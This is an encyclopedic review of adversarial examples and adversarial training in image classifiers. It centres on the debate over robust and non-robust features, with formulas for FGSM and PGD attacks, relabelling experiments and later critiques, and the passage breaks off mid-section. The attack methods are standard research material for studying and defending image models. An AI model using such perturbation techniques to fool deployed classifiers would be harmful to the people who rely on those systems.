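# Robust and non-robust features in adversarially trained networks: Allen-Zhu and Li's feature purification and rival accounts

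## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and two meanings of "feature"

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set size limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it although a person would not. In the best-known cases, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and shifts its pixel values by amounts too small to see. The network then gives the altered picture a wrong label, often with high confidence. Adversarial training, the defence that researchers have studied most, trains the network on altered inputs of this kind. It is partly effective, but researchers still disagree about what it changes inside the network.

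The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen wrong label, and found a tiny one for every image they tried. Random noise of the same size has much less effect. On one small network for reading handwritten digits, perturbations with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) raised the error rate to 100%, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks that had been trained separately, some of them on different data. This effect is called transfer.

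### How large a change the attacker may make

To a network, an image is a list of numbers. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes and the usual testing ground in this field, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Write x for that list and δ for the attacker's change, so that the network receives x + δ. The limit on δ is the perturbation radius ε, and it needs a norm, that is, a way to measure the size of a list of numbers. Two norms are common:

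- ℓ2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …) ≤ ε, the ordinary length of δ.
- ℓ∞: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε, the largest change to any single number.

The usual limits on changes to a CIFAR-10 image are 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 (about 0.031) in ℓ∞. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker can move one colour value through half its range or move every value by about 0.009. The ℓ∞ limit lets every value move by 0.031, for a total ℓ2 length of about 1.74. A claim of robustness therefore means little without a norm and a radius. Both norms are also rather crude measures of whether a person would care about a change. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) points out that the allowed changes could also include small rotations and smooth deformations, and that the right set depends on the domain.

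### Finding the perturbation

Networks learn by reducing a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network with weights θ does badly on input x with true label y. Clean training, meaning ordinary training on unmodified data, computes how the loss varies with the weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the *input* changes, and use it to change the input so that the loss rises.

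The fast gradient method (FGM) does this in a single step of the largest size allowed. In ℓ2 the step follows the gradient itself:

δ = ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂

In ℓ∞ every number moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The ℓ∞ version is the "fast gradient sign method", which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They also explained why such a small step does so much harm. If a unit computes a weighted sum w·x of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m, the change δ = ε·sign(w) pushes every term in the same direction and increases the sum by ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, this effect grows with n. Random noise has less effect because its pushes mostly cancel. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, one such step made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the test images.

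A single step assumes that the loss rises in a straight line, and over larger distances it doesn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the result back to the nearest permitted point whenever it strays outside the limit. In ℓ∞ each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where Π is the pulling back. (The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs; it is descent on the negative of the loss.) There is no guarantee that PGD finds the worst perturbation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but at very similar losses, and from this they conjectured that no attack based on gradients would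 do much better.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as one formula:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the altered images with their original labels. The perturbations have to be recomputed each time because every update changes the network being attacked.

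Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with the one-step attack, training on an equal mix of clean and altered digits, and cut the error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. But one-step training can fail badly at larger radii. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks fitted the narrow set of perturbations that one step produces and had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD did give resistance if the network was big enough, but very small networks put every image in the same class.

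Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each input within the limit. Nobody can check every permitted perturbation for a large network, so published robust accuracies usually give the share classified correctly under the strongest attack tried, and the true figure may be lower.

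On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the large network of Mądry and colleagues had 95.2% clean accuracy after clean training. After adversarial training it had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy has risen since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 98 adversarially trained models under the same limit, all tested with a stronger standard set of attacks. They average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. On average, the models' clean accuracy is still about 7.6 percentage points lower than that of cleanly trained networks of the same or a similar design.

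### A function of the input, or a neuron's weights

Researchers on both sides of the dispute talk about "features", and they do not mean the same thing.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* as any function from inputs to real numbers, such as one that measures how furry an image is. They shift and scale each function so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature in this sense exists whether or not any network computes it. For the features that a particular deep network uses, they take the values in its last layer before the output.

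Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li use "feature" differently in *Feature Purification* (2020), the theoretical paper at the centre of the dispute. For them, a feature is a hidden neuron's weight vector wᵢ, the list of numbers by which the neuron multiplies its inputs before adding them up. They presented the paper at FOCS 2021, a leading theoretical computer science conference held in February 2022, and last revised it in June 2022.

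We can call the function an *input feature* and the weight vector a *learned feature*. Every learned feature wᵢ defines an input feature, the function x ↦ wᵢ·x. Training can change some entries of a weight vector and leave the rest alone, whereas the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues classify the function as a whole.

Those definitions are for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. An input feature f is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label on unmodified data:

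E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ > 0, if some of that correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of every input:

E[ inf over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here, "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, describes this quantity as the feature's correlation with the label under attack. A useful feature that is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0 is a useful *non-robust* feature. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) still uses this vocabulary, but its definition is slightly different and requires a non-robust feature to correlate with some other class after the attack.

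### An example with two coordinates

Suppose each input has two coordinates and the labels y = ±1 are equally common. The first coordinate, x₁, equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. The second, x₂, is always 0.1·y. The attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.2, an ℓ∞ limit. Scaling each coordinate to variance one gives the two obvious input features, f₁(x) = x₁ and f₂(x) = 10·x₂.

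On clean data, f₂ is the better feature because its correlation with the label is 1, while that of f₁ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Under attack, the correlation of f₁ falls by 0.2 to 0.7. The attacker moves x₂ from 0.1·y to −0.1·y, so the correlation of f₂ falls from 1 to −1, which means f₂ always predicts the wrong label.

| Classifier uses | Correlation, clean | Correlation, attacked | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
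|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 0.9 | 0.7 | 95% | 95% |
| x₂ only | 1 | −1 | 100% | 0% |

Combining x₁ and x₂ doesn't solve the problem. Let a classifier predict the sign of x₁ + c·x₂. To be right in the 5% of cases where x₁ is wrong, it needs c above 10. But once c exceeds 8, the attacker can flip the answer on every input. So a classifier of this form with perfect clean accuracy has zero robust accuracy. Adversarial training pushes c towards zero, because in the worst case x₂ always points to the wrong answer.

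Tsipras and colleagues proved a more general result for data slightly more like images. They replace the single x₂ with d coordinates, each a very noisy reading of the label with mean η·y and variance 1. One such coordinate alone barely helps predict the label, but for η of at least 3/√d their average predicts it correctly more than 99% of the time, and an attacker with ε = 2η can reverse every mean at once. If x₁ is right with probability p, then any classifier with a clean error rate of e has robust accuracy of at most e·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has robust accuracy of at most 19%.

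The conflict depends on the data, though. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-coordinate example in which some classifier has perfect clean and robust accuracy. Adversarial training finds this classifier, which clean training misses, by ignoring the coordinate x₂ even though it is predictive.

Their definitions also include a less obvious kind of non-robust feature, a robust, useful feature mixed with useless ones, as they acknowledge with credit to Goh. Suppose the input has x₁ as above, no x₂, and 1,000 other coordinates that are unrelated to the label and vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. A neuron has a weight of 1 on x₁ and 0.01 on each of the others. On clean data the small weights add noise of about 0.16, too little to matter, and the neuron's sign is right about 95% of the time. An attacker who moves every coordinate by 0.2 shifts the neuron's value by 0.2 × (1 + 1,000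 × 0.01) = 2.2, which flips the sign on practically every input. The neuron therefore computes a useful non-robust feature under the definitions, even though deleting the small weights would leave just the robust feature x₁. Ilyas and colleagues answer that their experiments with relabelled images rule out this kind of construction in practice.

### What adversarial training might be doing

The two examples correspond to two answers. Tsipras and colleagues and Ilyas and colleagues hold that adversarial training makes a network *replace* features: weight moves off signals like x₂, which predict the label but flip under attack, and onto signals like x₁. On this view, clean accuracy falls because the network has stopped using real information. Allen-Zhu and Li hold that adversarial training mostly *cleans* features the network already has by removing a small contaminated part from each, a principle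 they call feature purification. Replacement should turn a neuron's weight vector in a new direction during adversarial training, whereas purification should leave its direction nearly unchanged.

A third possibility concerns the number of features. Networks can store more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this overlap may be a major cause of adversarial examples, perhaps the main one. They report that adversarial training controls the amount of superposition in small artificial models and in ResNet18, an image classifier. This explanation can be compatible with replacement. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained similar small models and concluded that adversarial training makes them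 drop their non-robust features, so they have fewer features to store and less overlap.

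## Training on relabelled adversarial images

The replacement view can only be right if the features that adversarial training discards help classify new, unmodified images. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues tested whether ordinary photographs contain such features. They used only clean training but changed the training images. In one experiment they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, and in another they tried to leave only the non-robust features useful.

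### Images rebuilt from a robust network

They started from a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which they had adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Let g(x) be the list of activations in its last layer before the output when it receives image x. For every training image x with label y, they drew another training image at random, whatever its class, and changed its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent to make

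‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

as small as possible. The finished image x_r got the label y. So a rebuilt "dog" may have started as a photograph of a truck, but in the robust network it produces almost the same activations as the original dog.

The random start is meant to keep the other features from predicting the new label. An image of a truck is equally likely to be the starting point for every class, so whatever remains of the truck is uncorrelated with the new label. This works only if the descent doesn't change the features that the robust network doesn't use. Ilyas and colleagues assumed that it doesn't, since they had no direct access to those features.

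They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images with standard training and tested it on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test set, with and without adversarial attacks. As a control, they also rebuilt the images using the activations of a cleanly trained network.

| How they trained the network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
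| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Clean training, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Clean training, images rebuilt from the clean network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained without attacks thus classified almost half of the test images correctly under attacks of size 0.25. The control shows that rebuilding the images does not by itself make a network trained on them robust. New networks with a different architecture showed the same pattern, so the rebuilt images do not just encode the weights of the network that produced them.

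The 21.85% is still far below the 70.90% of adversarial training. Part of the gap comes from the change of test set. When the images were rebuilt from random noise instead of photographs, robust accuracy at a limit of 0.25 was 77.33% on the network's own training images, 62.49% on test images rebuilt the same way and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

The robustness also depends on details of the training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with a smaller network and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. They first reported a robust accuracy of 3.65% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, which would have left little of the original finding, but corrected it to 18.93% in a May 2024 revision. Randomly flipping and cropping the images during training raised robust accuracy from 8.24% to 19.49%, while clean accuracy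 rose only from 77.82% to 81.79%. Changing the data alone therefore gives a network some robustness, though far less than adversarial training does.

### Images labelled with the attacker's target

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a cleanly trained ResNet-50 and chose a target class t for each training image x of class y. They used 100 steps of PGD to search for the image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from x that the network would most strongly assign to t, and stored the result with the label t. They then trained a new network in the ordinary way on only these images and tested it on unmodified images with their true labels.

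To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. It had two versions. In the random-target version, t was drawn at random for each image. In the fixed-target version, t was always the class after y in the dataset's numbering, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every truck was labelled "airplane".

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
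|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random t, labelled t | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed t, labelled t | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in nine broad animal groups, for which they used an ℓ2 limit of 3. The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret because guessing gives 10%, whereas the nine animal groups are very uneven in size (118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in them are kinds of dog). The CIFAR-10 results also held up on CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected later by other researchers, where accuracy was 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones.

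A network whose training images of dogs were all labelled "frog" still classified many unmodified dogs as "dog". Ilyas and colleagues argue that the perturbation towards "frog" adds real frog features to the picture, ones that people can't see. The new network learns to connect those features with the label "frog", and it recognizes frogs in the test set because unmodified photographs of frogs contain them too. It learns to recognize dogs in the same way, from images of cats, deer and other classes that were perturbed towards "dog".

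In the fixed-target version, every image labelled "dog" is a perturbed picture of a deer, so anything the new network learned about dogs must have come from those pictures.

The same team described the alternative in its published replies to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Suppose a network puts a large weight on a quantity unrelated to the label in new images. An attacker could exploit this quirk, but a second network trained on the resulting adversarial examples would learn the same quirk and do no better than chance on unmodified images.

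The critic Eric Wallace proposed that the second network is just a copy of the first, made through distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works between different architectures, so the second network can't be copying weights. They added that if it copies features, that is what they had hypothesized, and that copied features raise test accuracy only if they predict the label. The reply seems right, but it leaves open whether the copied features are all non-robust.

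### Why fixed targets are the harder test

With random targets, some of the 63.3% accuracy could come from robust features. Engstrom and colleagues give an example. Let a feature f be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let the attacker change it by at most 0.1, so that f is robust. Assigning labels at random reduces the correlation between f and the label to 0, but the attacker then shifts each image towards its new label, which raises the correlation to about 0.1. A network can learn from this weak correlation, and it will then do well on unmodified images, where f is ±1.

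Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this happens. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its ten weighted sums of the pixels, one per class, as his features. For linear features, a short calculation can prove that they withstand every perturbation up to a given size, here an ℓ2 distance of 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only these ten features. On the random-target images it reached a test accuracy of 23.5%, well above the 10% of guessing. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, since a deep network could extract more from robust features than a linear one. (He compares it with a total of 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet figure. The right comparison for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, which makes the leak look larger.)

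Fixed targets prevent this. In the example with cats and dogs, every cat has the label "dog", so f starts with a correlation of −1 and the attacker can only bring it to −0.9. A network that relies on f will therefore misclassify unmodified images. Accordingly, Goh's ten robust features gave 6.81% accuracy on the fixed-target version, which is worse than guessing. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%.

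The fixed-target images also show which features a network relies on more when visible and non-robust features both predict the training label. The network can learn to label images that look like dogs as frogs, or it can learn the non-robust frog features. On unmodified test images, relying on visible features would produce the shifted class, while relying on non-robust features would produce the true one. Ilyas and colleagues found that the trained network gave the true class for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted class for 16.2%. When they built the training images with an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% for the true class and 65.5% for the shifted one, apparently because perturbations made against a robust network contain few non-robust features to learn. With random targets, training on the robust network's images still gave 25.2% accuracy, probably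 because of the kind of leakage that Goh measured.

This result also bears on contaminated features, such as the earlier neuron that mixes the robust coordinate x₁ with 1,000 irrelevant ones. Suppose every input is perturbed by up to 0.2 per coordinate towards the opposite class and relabelled as that class. x₁ still mostly matches the old class, so its correlation with the new label is −0.7. The irrelevant coordinates have each shifted slightly towards the new label, and together they predict it almost perfectly. A network trained on this set learns to use x₁ with the wrong sign, to rely on the irrelevant coordinates, or both. On unmodified inputs the irrelevant coordinates are noise again, so the network does no better than chance.

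If all non-robust features in real networks were like this, the fixed-target experiment would have failed. It succeeded, so at least some of them predict the label without help from a robust part, but we can't tell from it how many do. A network could have plenty of contaminated features alongside a few useful non-robust ones, and 43.7% is far below 95.3%. Engstrom and colleagues write that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be "bugs", or that the dataset alone causes them.

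### Which architectures share the features

If non-robust features belong to the data, networks trained separately on similar data should pick up similar ones. A perturbation that flips a feature in one network would then flip it in another, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues therefore predicted that a ResNet-50's adversarial examples would most often fool the architectures that learn most from them.

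They tested five architectures: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. For each, they trained one network on the fixed-target images from a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on unmodified test images. They trained a second network on the original data and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. Test accuracies were between 25% and 50%, and transfer rates were between 60% and 100%. Architectures with higher accuracy had higher transfer rates, and this pattern held when they counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong class.

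There are only five points, and one of them is the source architecture itself. General similarity to a ResNet-50 might raise both numbers. But if two similar networks shared only meaningless quirks, each would be fooled by the other's adversarial examples and learn nothing useful from them, so the accuracies do add some evidence. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that do not transfer and found that networks learn nothing useful from them.

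### Two Gaussian classes

The relabelling experiments concern cleanly trained networks. To show what adversarial training would do to a useful but brittle feature, Ilyas and colleagues turned to a model simple enough to solve. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean y·μ and covariance matrix Σ. They take Σ to be diagonal, so it just lists the variance of each coordinate. The learner looks for the μ and Σ that make the data most probable, and then predicts

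sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

Each coordinate gets a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. A coordinate that varies very little within each class gets a large weight, because even a small difference between the class means is reliable. An attacker can exploit that weight by changing the coordinate slightly.

The attacker in this model moves each point to where the learner's current estimates make it least probable. The best way to do so is to push the point further away from the mean of its own class, and proportionally furthest along the coordinates with little variance. The learner then fits the distribution of the attacked points. The estimated mean doesn't change, but the estimated covariance becomes

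Σ_r = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4)

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the attacker's limit. Without an attacker 1/λ is zero, and the formula gives Σ back. The proof covers limits up to some threshold. It also replaces the limit on each perturbation with a limit on their average size, a difference that vanishes quickly as the number of coordinates grows.

Take two coordinates with variances 1 and 0.01, and set 1/λ = 0.1:

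- Variance 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.1 + √(0.1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.19.
- Variance 0.01 becomes 0.005 + 0.1 + √(0.001 + 0.000025) ≈ 0.14.

The weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so the weight on the brittle coordinate falls about fourteenfold, while the other falls by only about a sixth.

Suppose the means are 1 and 0.1. Each coordinate alone then identifies the class correctly 84% of the time. Clean training gives the coordinates weights of 1 and 10, with a clean accuracy of 92%. Adversarial training gives them weights of about 0.84 and 0.73, with a clean accuracy of 86%. The typical perturbation at this value of λ has an ℓ2 length of about 0.29. If an attacker moves every point that distance straight towards the wrong class, the cleanly trained classifier classifies 27% of points correctly and the adversarially trained one 76%.

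This is gradual replacement. The brittle coordinate accounted for half of the distance between the two classes' average scores before adversarial training and 8% of it afterwards, although it was as informative as the other coordinate. The weight vector turned by about 43 degrees, whereas on the purification view it should have hardly turned.

Two further theorems fill in the picture. The first concerns an attacker who has no fixed limit but pays a price C for larger perturbations. The extra loss that this attacker causes to the cleanly trained model is

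tr[(I + (C·Σ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

where d is the number of coordinates and tr adds up the diagonal entries. With C = 200 and variances of 1 and 0.01, this comes to about 3.01. Sharing the same total variance equally between the coordinates brings it down to 0.04, and the theorem says that an equal split is always the best case. In this model, then, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's ruler, which treats all directions alike, and the shape of the data. The other theorem says that, in the worst case over possible means, the gradient of the robust classifier lies closer to the line between the two class means. That fits an observation by Tsipras and colleagues, who noticed that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

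The model is limited as evidence because it has a single weight vector and no hidden neurons, and its attacker tries to make points improbable rather than misclassified. Above all, it assumes that the data contain a useful brittle coordinate. Only the experiments on real images can support that assumption, and several later studies have examined what "useful" means in those experiments.

### Learning without labels

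Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should help under many ways of learning, and not just when a network learns to predict labels. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 images from a robust network and from a clean one, as in the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. On each set they trained networks with four objectives. One was ordinary supervised classification. The other three use no labels:

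- In contrastive learning, the network learns to give two altered copies of an image similar activations and to keep different images apart.
- In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches of an image.
- In diffusion, it removes noise that the researchers have added.

They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of each network, using the labels of the rebuilt images, and tested it on ordinary images. To compare the objectives fairly, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on the original images. A score of 1 means the rebuilt images are as good for training as the originals.

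| Objective | Images rebuilt from a robust network | Images rebuilt from a clean network |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classification | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.896 | 0.307 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 |

The non-robust features were slightly better than the robust ones for supervised learning, and much worse for everything else. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one objective. They compare these features to backdoor patterns, meaningless marks that someone plants in training images and a classifier learns to associate with a label.

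They also made non-robust features from networks trained without labels, and these were useful mainly for the objective they came from. Images made from random noise with a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy under contrastive learning, but only 18.71% under supervised learning and 10.09% under masked image modelling. Similarly, a perturbation aimed at the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%, while one aimed directly at classification lowered it to 0.78%. The separation isn't complete, because a simplified contrastive attack, which only pushed an image's activations away from their original values, lowered accuracy to 33.20%.

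The comparison puts non-robust features at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues kept the images from the clean network within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of the unrelated starting photograph, but set no such limit for the images from the robust network. A method that learns without labels is unlikely to encode a faint signal on top of a photograph of something else, so the low scores may partly reflect how weak the signal was.

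The finding is consistent with the definition of a useful feature, which only requires a correlation with the label. It means that a network needs labels to learn these features. Adversarial training of classifiers uses labels, so the replacement account can still hold there. But the finding weakens the broader suggestion that non-robust features are as much a part of the world as ears and tails.

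### Medical images

Most of this evidence comes from small photographs of animals and vehicles. In April 2026, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extended the random-target experiment to five medical image collections, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, ultrasound images and CT scans. The researchers kept the training images that a cleanly trained network classified correctly, perturbed each one towards a random class within an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, relabelled them and trained a new network. They report balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally.

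The new network beat guessing on all five collections. It reached 59.24% accuracy on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays, which have two classes. Because the targets were random, robust features may have leaked into these results as they did on CIFAR-10, and there was no fixed-target version to rule that out.

The same study also compared clean with adversarial training, which is closer to the question of what adversarial training removes. On the tissue slides, balanced accuracy on unmodified images was 88.55% after clean training and 76.08% after adversarial training. For retinal scans the figures were 82.90% and 72.60%. On images with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar defects, the order reversed:

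| Collection | Defective images, clean training | Defective images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Adversarially trained networks did better on defective images in four of the five collections, all except the chest X-rays. If adversarial training does discard useful features here, those features help only as long as new images look like the training images. The drop in clean accuracy is consistent with replacement but does not establish it, because adversarial training could also lower accuracy in other ways.

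### Photographs that only the robust network gets right

A feature that helps on average can still mislead on particular images. In October 2026 Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. They compared a cleanly trained ResNet-50 with one that had undergone adversarial training at an ℓ2 limit of 1:

| Which network is right | Photographs | Share |
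|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.14% |
| Only the cleanly trained one | 5,002 | 10.00% |
| Only the adversarially trained one | 2,140 | 4.28% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.57% |

They call the 2,140 photographs the Jammed Set, and they argue that non-robust features mislead the cleanly trained network about them. With other architectures and limits, the set made up between 3.1% and 5.3% of the photographs.

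Much of their evidence comes from removing fine detail. When they filtered out the high frequencies, the cleanly trained network correctly classified 31.8% of the Jammed Set, up from zero. On photographs that only this network had got right, stronger filtering reduced its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. They also transplanted the fine detail of jammed photographs onto photographs that both networks had classified correctly. In only 0.17% of these cases did the cleanly trained network repeat the wrong class it had given the jammed photograph. So the detail causes the error only in combination with the picture it came from.

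Small shifts had a similar effect. Cropping 2% at the edges and resizing moved 738 of the 2,140 photographs out of the Jammed Set and 873 others into it. Membership also depended heavily on the network, with the Jammed Sets of two different architectures typically sharing less than 15% of their combined members.

These results are consistent with the claim that non-robust features are useful, since usefulness is an average. By these counts, adversarial training loses 5,002 photographs and gains 2,140, a net loss of 5.7 percentage points. It is less clear whether non-robust features cause the gains. Any two networks disagree about some photographs, and the weaker one will be right about a few of them. The Jammed Set also starts at 0% accuracy by definition, so any change to the photographs can only raise it, and a small crop will change the predictions for borderline cases. Zhang and colleagues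 do not compare two cleanly trained networks in the same way, and without that baseline it is hard to say how much of the 4.28% is due to non-robust features.

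## Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

The relabelling experiments do not show how many adversarial perturbations contain useful features. In 2019 Nakkiran built adversarial examples without useful features, and in 2026 another group tried to measure how often ordinary attacks produce such examples.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran's attacker targets one network f, but also has ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀ with the same architecture (ResNet-18) and the same training data. They differ only in their random starting weights. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that f assigns to a wrong class t while the other ten still see the true class y. To find it, he runs PGD to lower

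L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term is the usual one, and the second grows when the other networks misclassify the image. Nakkiran reasons that an ordinary step from "dog" towards "airplane" has two parts. One adds something typical of airplane pictures, such as blue, and so affects every network. The other exploits quirks of f alone. The second term penalizes the part that affects every network.

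He then trained a new ResNet-18, which the attacker had never used, and counted how often it predicted the attacker's target class:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ2 limit 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 limit 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

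Next he repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which every perturbed dog, for example, gets the label "frog" and a new network trains on the result. With ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations, the new network gave the true class for 23.7% of unmodified test images and the shifted class (frog for a dog) for 40.4%. With his perturbations, the figures were 2.5% and 75.9%. The network trained on his images learned to label dogs as frogs because the visible dog was the only feature that predicted the label.

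However, the second term of his loss, which keeps frog features out, also falls when a perturbation adds extra *dog* features. Training on the relabelled images would then strengthen the network's association of dog features with the label "frog", so the loss is partly responsible for the failure of that training. The experiment does establish that nearly every test image has a perturbation of this kind within the usual limit.

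Nakkiran also gave an example where the data have no brittle direction. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands ℓ∞ attacks of up to 0.9. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The vulnerability arose because the network bent its decision boundary around mislabelled points.

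### What the claim of Ilyas and colleagues covers

Ilyas and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's result and cited it in a footnote to their paper. Their main thesis is that adversarial vulnerability is "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing ...". The footnote makes the weaker claim that useful non-robust features exist and networks will keep using them unless something discourages it, but that vulnerability may also have other causes.

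The claim is therefore only that adversarial examples will remain even if engineers fix every bug. Any particular adversarial example may or may not use a feature of the data, and the claim doesn't specify how many do. Engstrom and colleagues even counted Nakkiran's result in their favour. His perturbations don't transfer to other networks, and networks trained on them learn nothing useful. This fits the pattern that architectures that learn more from a ResNet-50's adversarial examples are also more easily fooled by them.

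Nakkiran's second objection, which this reply does not answer, is that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct another function that agrees with it on all real data but changes sharply just outside that data. The definition counts this function as useful and non-robust, whatever the data look like. Whether a feature "belongs to the data" then depends on which functions networks actually learn, which one can try to measure.

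### Scoring a perturbation with other networks

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues proposed such a measurement. They use "adversarial bug" for an adversarial example that doesn't work by adding or removing non-robust features, and regard it as a blind spot of one set of weights. To find bugs, they attack one network and measure how four others respond. The four have the same architecture and training procedure but different random seeds. Their average output probabilities are written f̃(x).

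For an original image x_src with label y_src, and its perturbed version x_adv, which the attacked network assigns to y_adv, the score is

JS_Δ = JS( f̃(x_src) ‖ f̃(x_adv) ) / ρ(y_src, y_adv)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for two unmodified images, one from each class. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the other networks' outputs as much as replacing a real cat image with a real dog image would. A score near 0 means their outputs barely changed, so the perturbation exploited something peculiar to the attacked network.

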